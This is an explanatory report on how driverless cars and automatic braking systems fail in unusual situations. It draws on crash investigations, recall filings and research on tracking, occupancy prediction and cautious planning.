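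Removing the pause would have helped only a little by itself. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Braking immediately under that limit would have cut the impact speed to roughly 35 miles an hour. With the higher limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23.

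Two other safeguards failed that night. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and NTSB concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity if she had been watching the road. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's automatic brakes, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, those brakes prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

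Uber then changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. The company also removed the one-second pause, allowed emergency braking even when a crash was unavoidable, and left Volvo's automatic braking system switched on. It put a second operator in each car and monitored both operators' attention in real time.

Uber replayed the crash data through its new software and reported to the NTSB that the software classified Herzberg correctly 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent. Uber also said that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

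### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. A driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane then hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) pieced together the analysis's timelines and disputed some of its conclusions.

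The taxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. While she crossed its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because its learned prediction model forecast that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California law that requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. The taxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility.

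The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of the taxi and 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The taxi's tracking of her became intermittent within a second of the first impact. Its software ordered braking 0.25 seconds before contact, because it had detected something in the road ahead. The taxi slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour before it hit her.

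Cruise later wrote that its car "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent was more cautious, concluding that the collision might not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Exponent's own figures make that hard to accept. When the Nissan hit her, the taxi was about 23 metres from the point of contact and travelling at 17.6 miles an hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in less than five metres. Even after taking a full second to confirm what had happened, it could have stopped well short of her.

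Koopman also argues that the taxi could have avoided her by responding as soon as she entered its lane. This would have required detecting her instantly, because Exponent calculated that the taxi had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when she landed. The taxi would have had a better chance if it had responded to the first collision. Exponent estimated that a human driver would need two to three seconds to react to such an unexpected hazard at night, and over a second more to brake, so most people would probably have hit her too, though a computer that reacts faster than a person should be able to do better.

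The dragging began because the taxi's collision software was using a track that did not match her true position. Just before contact, only her raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors that the software relied on. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map had mislabelled the lane's edge, which also contributed to the dragging.

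The taxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second and then moved off with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. It stopped the car only because a wheel was turning at the wrong speed. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote-assistance staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

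Unlike in Tempe, changing classifications did not cause the worst of the harm. Exponent notes that the collision software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person, so it would have responded the same way to a correctly labelled pedestrian in the wrong place. The more serious gap was that the software did not retain the fact that someone had been there, which Koopman calls the "vanishing pedestrian" problem. A person who has just been hit a few feet away must still be nearby, even if the sensors lose her. He recommends that after a collision a car stay still until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance.

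This complicates Xiao and colleagues' claim. The woman's flight violated the assumption of smooth motion, but the assumption that people continue to exist was true, and the software would have done better by relying on it more.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covers 950 driverless systems, updated software would have kept the taxi stationary after the impact. The update changed how the cars detected and responded to collisions, but it did not address the earlier failure to anticipate that the Nissan might hit the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying in part that the company had not disclosed the dragging. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved collisions, and closed the federal investigation in January 2025. By then, Cruise had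 ceased business and none of its driving systems remained on public roads.

### Measuring the effect of abrupt motion

The two crashes show how particular systems failed, but not how often sudden movement causes errors. Rao and colleagues come closer to measuring this in their work on prediction. They score each recorded path by how badly a basic model predicts it, how close it comes to a collision, and how complex the movement is. The complexity score uses yaw rate (how fast a vehicle turns) and jerk (how suddenly its acceleration changes). They keep the scores separate because a rare movement can be easy to predict and a common one can be dangerous.

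The training method also alters recorded paths, for example by shifting them or leaving out some positions, so the model learns from messier histories. Its gains on the hardest cases suggest that learned models can get better at predicting difficult movements without collecting more data. But the results don't show how much the method helps with abrupt movements specifically, since a path can be hard to predict for other reasons. The model also needs a list of each road user's past positions. In Tempe and San Francisco, the problem began before prediction, when the software discarded or lost that history.

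Xiao and colleagues' claim about time has not been tested, so the size of the effect is unknown. A direct test would change only the timing. Researchers could take a recording of a pedestrian crossing the road, delete three frames or hide her until the last half second, and compare the system's errors on the edited and original versions. The road, the weather and the pedestrian would be the same in both, so their rarity could not explain any difference in errors.

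Such a test should also let the system drive in simulation, because a few lost frames may matter far more 15 metres from a pedestrian than on an empty road. It would be worth repeating with different limits on how long the software keeps a lost track. A longer limit might have helped in San Francisco, but it could also make a car brake for people who are no longer there.

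## What happens when objects do not look or hold together as expected?

Even a perfect track represents a road user in simplified form. For most vehicles and pedestrians, the software stores a box described by seven numbers: three for its position, three for its size and one for the direction it faces. The software may store little else apart from a label such as "car" or "cyclist".

The box works well because ordinary traffic is regular. Most road users keep one shape and travel the way they face. Cameras can pick them out by familiar parts, such as wheels or legs, and by their contrast with the background. They stand on a surface the car can drive on. Engineers write some of these assumptions into the software, and networks learn others from recordings in which the assumptions nearly always hold. Xiao and colleagues' third claim covers such assumptions about space as well as those about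 time. Recall filings and track tests show what happens when these assumptions fail.

### A bus with a hidden front

An articulated bus has two sections that pivot at a joint, so the movement of one section does not show how the whole bus is moving, as it would for a rigid van. If an 18-metre bus bends 40 degrees in the middle, a box that fits around it is about 5.6 metres wide, more than twice the width of the bus, and over half of the box is empty road. Software that represents the bus with a single box must either treat that empty road as blocked or use a smaller box that leaves part of the bus outside.

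Giving each section its own box solves this problem, but the software then needs a rule for how the two boxes move together. That rule failed on 23 March 2023, when a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's filing with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead. Once the bus was in the car's lane, its rear section blocked the view of the front section. The bus then slowed, but the software calculated that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

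The software relied on a forecast for the front section of the bus, which it couldn't see, when the visible rear section was already slowing. It did represent both sections, so the failure was not quite one of assuming that a vehicle is a single rigid box. A simpler tracker that followed only the back of the bus might have done better.

To illustrate the effect of a late reaction, suppose the car was ten metres behind the bus, with both travelling at 20 miles an hour, when the bus began to slow at 3 metres per second squared. If the car braked equally hard one second later, it would stop about a metre short of the bus. Without braking, it would hit the bus 2.6 seconds after the bus began to slow, at a closing speed of about 17 miles an hour.

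Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release ten weeks before the crash. It updated all its cars two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 driving systems, and Cruise found no other collisions with the same cause.

### A pickup truck towed at an angle

Wheels roll forwards and backwards but hardly slide sideways, so a vehicle's heading is a good guide to where it will go. This is especially useful for a parked car that is about to pull out, because it has a heading before it has any speed. If a vehicle moves at speed $v$ and its heading makes an angle $\theta$ with the lane, a simple forecast of its speed along and across the lane is

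$$v_{\text{along}}=v\cos\theta, \qquad v_{\text{across}}=v\sin\theta$$

A towed vehicle can move in a direction it isn't facing. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle that made it stick out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

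Both impacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, which Waymo (2024) blamed on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

Such a mismatch can make the formula's forecast wrong. If the pickup was travelling along the road at 20 miles an hour but pointing 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the formula would predict sideways movement of about three metres a second. Within about a second, the forecast would show most of a lane as clear while the pickup was still blocking it. The angle and speed are illustrative, and Waymo's actual prediction model is more complicated.

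Two Waymo cars hit the same truck within minutes, in a configuration that Waymo called "exceptionally rare". That description is probably accurate, but the cars shared software, so the collisions were not independent. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 driving systems.

### People without the usual parts

People appear in more varied shapes than vans do. A detector trained mostly on whole, upright pedestrians may come to rely on seeing a head above a torso above two legs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give this as an example of a fault that Mobileye's Meteor tool might propose. In their example, the detector gives too little weight to a visible part of a person when a barrier, bulky clothing or the edge of the image hides the rest.

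Meteor would test the hypothesis by searching for images matching descriptions such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the detector's error on these images was significantly higher than average, Meteor would accept the hypothesis and use the images for further training.

That procedure can find a weakness without establishing its cause. Any detector will probably do worse on half-hidden people because fewer pixels show them. A more convincing test would be to take pictures of whole pedestrians, cover the legs in one copy and an equal area of torso in another, and compare the results. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present the hypothesis as an illustration and don't report how common the fault is.

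People lying down also depart from the usual shape. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, reported a fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). If one of its cars was stopped or barely moving and a person lay right beside it, the car could drive off without continuing to detect that person. Zoox said a separate system detected impacts and alerted remote staff if a collision had put the person there. The person's position may have mattered as much as their posture, since the filing describes the risk only at certain places around the vehicle.

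Colour can mislead a detector too. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. It had apparently not been trained on rain or roadworks, where people often wear yellow. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 upright yellow shapes, of which 998 are road signs and two are people in raincoats. A network that labelled them all as signs would be right 99.8% of the time, so training would do very little to make it use features such as a face or legs.

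### Reflective clothing at night

People wear reflective clothing because contrast makes them easier for drivers to see. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether it also helps cars that brake automatically for pedestrians. They used the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each drove at 25 miles an hour in the dark towards an adult-sized dummy moving across a crosswalk, from the near side in some runs and the far side in others.

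The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips followed a pattern that helps human drivers, who quickly recognise moving joints as someone walking. The researchers also varied the lighting at the crosswalk, from none to 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends. They used low-beam headlights for 24 combinations of direction, clothing and lighting, and high beams for two more conditions with black clothing.

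The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of 55 trials, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in one of 53 (2%). The table shows how much speed the Honda and the Mazda lost on average with low beams, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). In the table, 100% would mean the car always stopped in time.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
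|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

More contrast did not always help. Neither car slowed at all for the reflective strips. Under the brightest lighting, the Mazda slowed by 84% for black clothes but did not slow when strips were added to them. The jacket helped the Mazda in the dark but not under the brightest lights, and it made the Honda perform worse whenever there was any lighting.

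Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the dummy's outline into pieces, so the software no longer detected a complete human form, though they say the reason is unclear. Their explanation would fit Mobileye's hypothesis about heads, torsos and legs, but the experiment didn't examine what the software detected.

The hit rates don't predict crash rates on real roads, because the team chose difficult conditions and stopped testing a condition early if a car repeatedly failed or succeeded. Real road workers usually wear strips on bright orange or yellow material, which might preserve the wearer's outline. The tests also covered driver-assistance systems from three cars, not driverless taxis. But the Honda had earned IIHS's second-highest rating, "advanced", in an earlier night-time test with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies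 may encourage carmakers to design for the dummy, and recommend testing with more kinds of clothing.

The Subaru faced the same strips and stopped in every trial but one, in which it still lost more than 80% of its speed. This counts against a stronger version of Xiao and colleagues' claim. Automatic braking can work despite unusual clothing, and the fault lay in the design of particular braking systems.

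### Floodwater

Software that divides the scene into road and obstacles has no obvious category for a flooded lane. The water is flat like a road and has no height for a bounding box to enclose, but it can carry a car away.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that the flood swept the car into a creek. Perception had partly worked, but the car's response to the hazard was inadequate.

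Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. As an interim remedy, it altered its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, but it didn't change how the cars judged water. A month later, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before forecasters had issued a flash-flood advisory, and another empty Waymo got stuck. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that such alerts were only one of its inputs. It didn't answer the newspaper's question about what a car would do if the water came from a burst main, which no weather forecast would predict. One passenger said her taxi got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into floodwater.

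By September, Waymo had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route, and had reopened its San Antonio service, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). But during heavy rain on 18 November, one Waymo blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another sat disabled on a flooded road, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described. Stopping at the edge of deep water may be right even if it blocks traffic, so these reports don't show that the new software failed to detect the floods. Waymo still relies partly on keeping cars off the road, however. It suspended its Bay Area service that day and again on 23 November before more storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

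### Smoke and birds

Smoke has no surface, and its edge shifts with the wind. A car can drive through it, so the danger usually comes from what it hides. Software that treats smoke and steam as solid will make the car brake for steam from a manhole, but if the software ignores them, the car may drive into a fire scene.

An empty Zoox taxi drove into an emergency scene in Las Vegas on 20 June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Heavy smoke hid the firefighters' work, and nobody had yet put out traffic cones. The taxi braked hard while trying to steer away, and a remote worker guided it back out. The emergency crew then closed two of the three lanes with cones.

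Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) noted that Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars a week after the regulator's letter about emergency scenes. Zoox wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that it knew of no similar event in its history. On 15 July it released software that was meant to improve how its cars detect and respond to heavy smoke. The missing cones probably mattered, because cones are familiar objects and would have marked the edge of a hazard that had no clear edge.

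A flock of birds causes a similar problem for measurement. Time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, and a flock has no single distance. For a car travelling at 30 miles an hour, with the nearest bird 15 metres ahead, the middle of the flock at 25 metres and the farthest bird at 35, the time to collision is 1.1, 1.9 or 2.6 seconds, depending on which point is used. The flock has no single velocity either. If half the birds take off to the left and half to the right, their average velocity is zero, and a prediction based on that average would wrongly keep the flock in the road.

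Calculating a time for every bird would require software to detect and track each one. Xu and colleagues point out that automatic collision scores need labelled positions and future paths for everything nearby, which is impractical for novel or hard-to-detect objects. For part of their dataset, they instead had experts rate three possible paths for the car from 0 to 10. People can judge, without measuring anything, that braking gently for pigeons is sensible, though their ratings are slower to collect and harder to repeat.

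### Adding more kinds of sensor

The best reply to the examples involving colour and contrast is that a car can also use lidar and radar. Lidar measures the distance to a raincoat whatever its colour, so the car has evidence that something person-sized is in the road even if its camera software has labelled the coat a sign. Radar can also work through smoke that blocks a camera's view.

A second sensor helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss one pedestrian in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as a person almost completely hidden behind a van, both will miss about one pedestrian in 10,000, or 100 times as many.

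The braking tests show that adding radar isn't sufficient. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that didn't respond to the reflective strips had radar. Designers may require the camera to confirm a radar detection before the car brakes, because radar also picks up harmless metal objects. A car with that rule would avoid some false alarms but would still fail to brake for a pedestrian its camera didn't recognise.

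Sensors also do not determine how an object will move or what the car should do about it. Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and cameras, but two of them still hit the towed pickup. In June 2024, Waymo recalled 672 driving systems that could fail to avoid "a pole or similar object", according to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024). Lidar can detect a solid, upright pole fairly easily, so the fault was probably in the software or the map.

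### Detecting filled space

Another approach is to predict occupancy instead of fitting a box around each object. Occupancy methods divide the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimate whether each one is empty or filled. The planner can then avoid filled space without identifying what fills it. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) argues that this captures irregular hazards that boxes and fixed lists of object types miss. *A Coarse-to-Fine Approach to Multi-Modality 3D Occupancy Grounding* (2025) gives the example of an excavator, whose shape is hard to describe with a box because of its arm. Occupancy methods would also capture the bend in an articulated bus.

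Representing a scene in this much detail takes a lot of computation. A space 100 metres square and four metres high contains five million cubes with 20-centimetre sides. Halving the sides would raise the number to 40 million, but a plank lying in the road might be too thin to show up reliably with the larger cubes.

Many occupancy networks also label each cube, which brings back the problem of naming objects. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows an earlier method confidently labelling a piece of clothing as a bicyclist. The paper's method stores a typical pattern of features, called a prototype, for each known type of object. A cube that matches no prototype well gets a higher unfamiliarity score. On one dataset, the method improved detection of unfamiliar objects by 19.34 points on a standard measure. It also improved a score for rare known types by 24.8%. These are large gains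 on research benchmarks, but they don't show whether a car would drive more safely.

Cameras and lidar also can't see the far side of an object, so the network has to estimate which hidden cubes are filled. Zhang and colleagues argue that current methods rely too heavily on geometric consistency for this, and their replacement fills hidden regions with features typical of known objects. Either approach could be wrong if the object has an unusual shape. *VoxSAOR* (2026) argues that most occupancy methods implicitly treat the features extracted from images as stable evidence, and proposes estimating how uncertain those features are.

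### Plastic bags and deep water

Detecting that a space is filled doesn't establish whether a car can safely drive through it. A plastic bag 40 centimetres across and a concrete block of the same size would each fill about eight of the 20-centimetre cubes. The car should avoid the block, but drive over the bag if traffic is close behind.

Sudden braking for harmless things has already hurt people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a TechCrunch investigation that found dozens of injuries, including sprains and whiplash, to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2025. The most common cause was sharp braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Engadget also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that automated cars often stop dangerously for harmless objects by the road.

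Movement can help distinguish a bag from a solid object, since a bag flutters and slides in the wind of passing cars. But a bag caught on a kerb may lie still, and one with a brick inside looks much the same as one full of leaves. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the scenarios Meteor finds include loose rubbish that becomes an obstacle and drivable ground that looks like a hazard. Training on many such examples should improve a car's guesses about weight and hardness, which no camera or lidar measures directly.

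The depth of water on a road is even harder to judge. A sensor two metres above the ground views a puddle 30 metres away at an angle of less than four degrees. At that angle, still water reflects about two-thirds of the light that hits it, mostly away from the car. Mud in the water scatters much of the rest before it reaches the road. A puddle two centimetres deep could therefore look the same as one a metre deep.

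A car with a map of road heights could estimate the depth of floodwater by locating the water's edge. If the edge is 60 centimetres higher than the lowest point of the road, the water at that point should be about 60 centimetres deep. This would work for a dip under a railway bridge, provided the map was accurate and the car could find the edge in heavy rain. It would not reveal a fast current, or a hole where the flood had washed the road away.

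## How should a car act when it cannot be sure what comes next?

A car that can't judge the depth of a flood can stop at the water's edge. But most uncertainty on the road concerns what other people will do, and a car that stopped whenever somebody might do something dangerous would make little progress. The planning software needs a way to choose a speed that accounts for possibilities such as another driver running a red light.

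### A green light and a driver who may not stop

A car is approaching a junction at 30 miles an hour on a green light, and another car is approaching from the side at the same speed. The first car can hold its speed or slow to 20. Suppose that slowing costs its passenger three seconds, worth two cents, and that a collision costs $200,000 (all the costs and probabilities in this example are illustrative). If $p$ is the probability that slowing will prevent a collision, it is worthwhile when

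$$p\times 200{,}000>0.02, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p>\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

If drivers run the light at one change in 500, and slowing would prevent a collision in one of every 50,000 violations, $p$ is one in 25 million and the car should hold its speed. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and meets three lights a mile, slowing at every green light would also add 10,000 hours of travel a week. But slowing would be worthwhile if the true probability were three times as high, and it is hard to measure such a rare event that precisely.

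The calculation changes once the automated car has evidence about this particular driver. If the other car is close to its stop line and still not braking, $p$ might rise to 1%, which is 100,000 times the threshold. But by then there may be little time left. The table assumes that the two cars will reach the same spot at the same time, five metres past the other driver's stop line, and that the automated car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

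| When the car decides that the other driver won't stop | Time left | Result at 30 mph | Result at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m before the line, when stopping would take firm braking | 2.0 s | Stops 8 m short | Stops 8 m short |
| 13 m before the line, when even emergency braking would barely be enough | 1.3 s | Reaches the spot at 11 mph | Stops 2 m short |
| At the line | 0.4 s | Reaches the spot at 30 mph | Reaches the spot at 20 mph |

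A car that brakes at 22 metres will avoid the collision, but it will also brake for every driver who merely stops late. If it waits until 13 metres, it will brake needlessly less often but can no longer stop in time from 30 miles an hour. A sensible compromise is to slow down slightly at the first sign of trouble, which has little downside and gives the car more time to detect what the other driver is doing.

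### Reasonable assumptions about other drivers

Responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and a colleague at Mobileye proposed in 2017, replaces these probabilities with assumed fixed limits on how badly other road users will behave. Some limit is unavoidable because an oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line at any moment, and even the hardest braking would not always prevent a crash.

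The clearest example is the gap behind another car. The rules assume that the car in front will brake no harder than $b_{\max}$. The car behind, travelling at $v_r$, may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. If the front car is travelling at $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

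For two cars at 30 miles an hour, with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking limits of 5 and 8, the gap is about 16.5 metres. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the assumption about braking no longer holds. The last term disappears, and the car behind could need 27.7 metres. The car behind may therefore crash even if it kept the required gap, although under these rules it would not be to blame.

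Under the rules, a car with a green light may expect others to respect its right of way, but if someone runs the red light and the car can avoid a crash without causing another, it must do so.

This approach lets engineers check whether a car kept to its limits, and if every road user did the same, they would not collide. But engineers have to choose those limits. More pessimistic limits protect against more violations, but they also make the car slower and leave larger gaps for other drivers to cut into. In many long-tail events, someone exceeds the chosen limits, so the method makes the remaining risk explicit but does not estimate its size.

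### Driving past what the car cannot see

A hidden pedestrian gives no warning at all, so the car has to allow for her before it has any evidence that she exists. If it travels at speed $v$, takes $t$ seconds to respond and brakes at $a$, it can stop within a visible distance $d$ when

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v\le\sqrt{a^2t^2+2ad}-at$$

With braking at 7 metres per second squared, the highest safe speeds are:

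| Distance at which a person appears | Response in 0.5 s | Response in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 12 mph | 7 mph |
| 10 m | 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 15 m | 26 mph | 17 mph |
| 20 m | 30 mph | 21 mph |

Fast reactions help a great deal and are an advantage of automated cars. Reaction time includes the time the tracking software needs to confirm a detection.

Parked cars make the problem harder because someone could step out at any distance, including one metre ahead. What protects her then is the sideways gap $g$ between the parked cars and the moving car's path. If she runs at speed $w$, she enters that path after $g/w$ seconds. The front of the car must either get past her by then or stop before it reaches her. One of these is always possible only if the stopping distance is no more than $vg/w$, which gives

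$$v\le 2a\left(\frac{g}{w}-t\right)$$

If a child runs at 3 metres a second and the car takes half a second to respond, the car can safely travel at about 16 miles an hour with a three-metre gap and about 5 with a two-metre gap. No speed is safe with a gap of 1.5 metres. Most city streets are too narrow for a car to meet this standard beside every parked van, so it has to slow down most where children are likely.

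### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later and wrote that she had run from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video, gives a different account of the traffic: five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign, and the girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

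The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Waymo told Fox News that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

Waymo's figures also show that the car could have stopped in time from a slightly lower speed. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 miles an hour to 6, and would have needed 4.1 metres, about half a metre more, to stop completely. From 15 miles an hour, the same reaction would have stopped it in only 3.2 metres. On the same assumptions, Waymo's model of a human driver begins braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car did, but would also have stopped in time from about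 13 miles an hour.

That supports Koopman's objection, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, that Waymo's model tests only how a driver reacts once the child is visible. It leaves out the caution a careful driver would already have shown during a school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the child was doing before she emerged.

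NTSB's preliminary report confirms the figure of 17 miles an hour but gives no impact speed. The agency had not determined a probable cause when it published the report in March. NHTSA is examining whether the car drove with appropriate caution so close to a school, and how it behaved after the impact.

### When caution causes harm

The Santa Monica crash is unusual among Waymo's, so it does not by itself show that automated cars should simply drive more cautiously. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. It found only one, the Santa Monica crash, in which a moving Waymo hit another vehicle or a pedestrian and could plausibly bear some responsibility. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

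In 24 of those 48 crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, as any driver should, so these are not evidence of excessive caution. Six happened while it was yielding, and at least two may have happened after it braked for no good reason. In one of these two, the Waymo had stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed.

Most of Waymo's own possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. The car that strayed onto a San Francisco freeway in October 2025 stopped where there was no shoulder, and four vehicles got around it in the two minutes and 18 seconds before the crash. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Staying still was wrong in his case, though it would have been right in 2023, when a woman was under a Cruise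 taxi.

Hard braking can also injure people inside the car, as the workplace-safety records behind TechCrunch's investigation of test-driver injuries show. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes a Waymo that braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. That braking may well have been justified, but BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that another driver, in Phoenix, missed more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. The records don't include mileage, so they can't show how often this happens.

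### Recognising the unfamiliar

A car could limit these drawbacks by reserving its caution for situations it can't interpret reliably. That requires out-of-distribution detection, which estimates whether the current scene is unlike the training data.

The obvious place to look is the network's own confidence, but this can mislead. A typical classifier gives each label a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

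$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a detector knows only signs, cars and pedestrians, and a child in a yellow raincoat gets scores of 8, 2 and 1 because her coat is the colour of a sign. The softmax formula converts these scores into a 99.7% probability of "sign". The network has no label for "none of these", so the probability measures only how the "sign" score compares with the scores for "car" and "pedestrian".

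Engineers can instead train several networks separately and measure how much their predictions disagree. The predictions should be similar in familiar scenes and may diverge in unfamiliar ones. If five networks predict that a cyclist will be within 20 centimetres of the same point, the planner can rely on that forecast more than if their predictions are spread over four metres. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. If their training data includes no yellow raincoats, all five may classify one as a sign with high confidence.

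Zhang and colleagues' occupancy method compares each object with stored prototypes instead of relying on the network's confidence. This approach works less well for familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as a worker holding a stop sign, because each object looks normal on its own.

Koopman considers the problem far from solved because learned models tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. Recent incidents suggest he is right. On 4 July 2026, at least two Waymos in San Francisco drove through lit fireworks, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). One of them, which was empty, caught fire. The reports don't establish whether the software missed the fireworks or detected them and judged them harmless, but neither car responded to the danger in time.

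A car that detects a situation it can't handle still needs a safe way to respond. The Waymo on the freeway stopped because it was not qualified to continue, and the Waymo in San Antonio detected deep water but drove on.

### Asking a person for help

When a driverless taxi can't be sure what comes next, it often contacts a remote assistant. Koopman argues that the taxis depend on these people for safety and that four things have to go right. The car must detect when it needs help. The assistant must understand the scene, including what happened before the call, such as whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit. The assistant must also have enough time and control to fix the problem, and understanding a complicated scene may take tens of seconds. Finally, companies must train and monitor assistants to keep their mistakes rare, because the car often can't detect bad advice.

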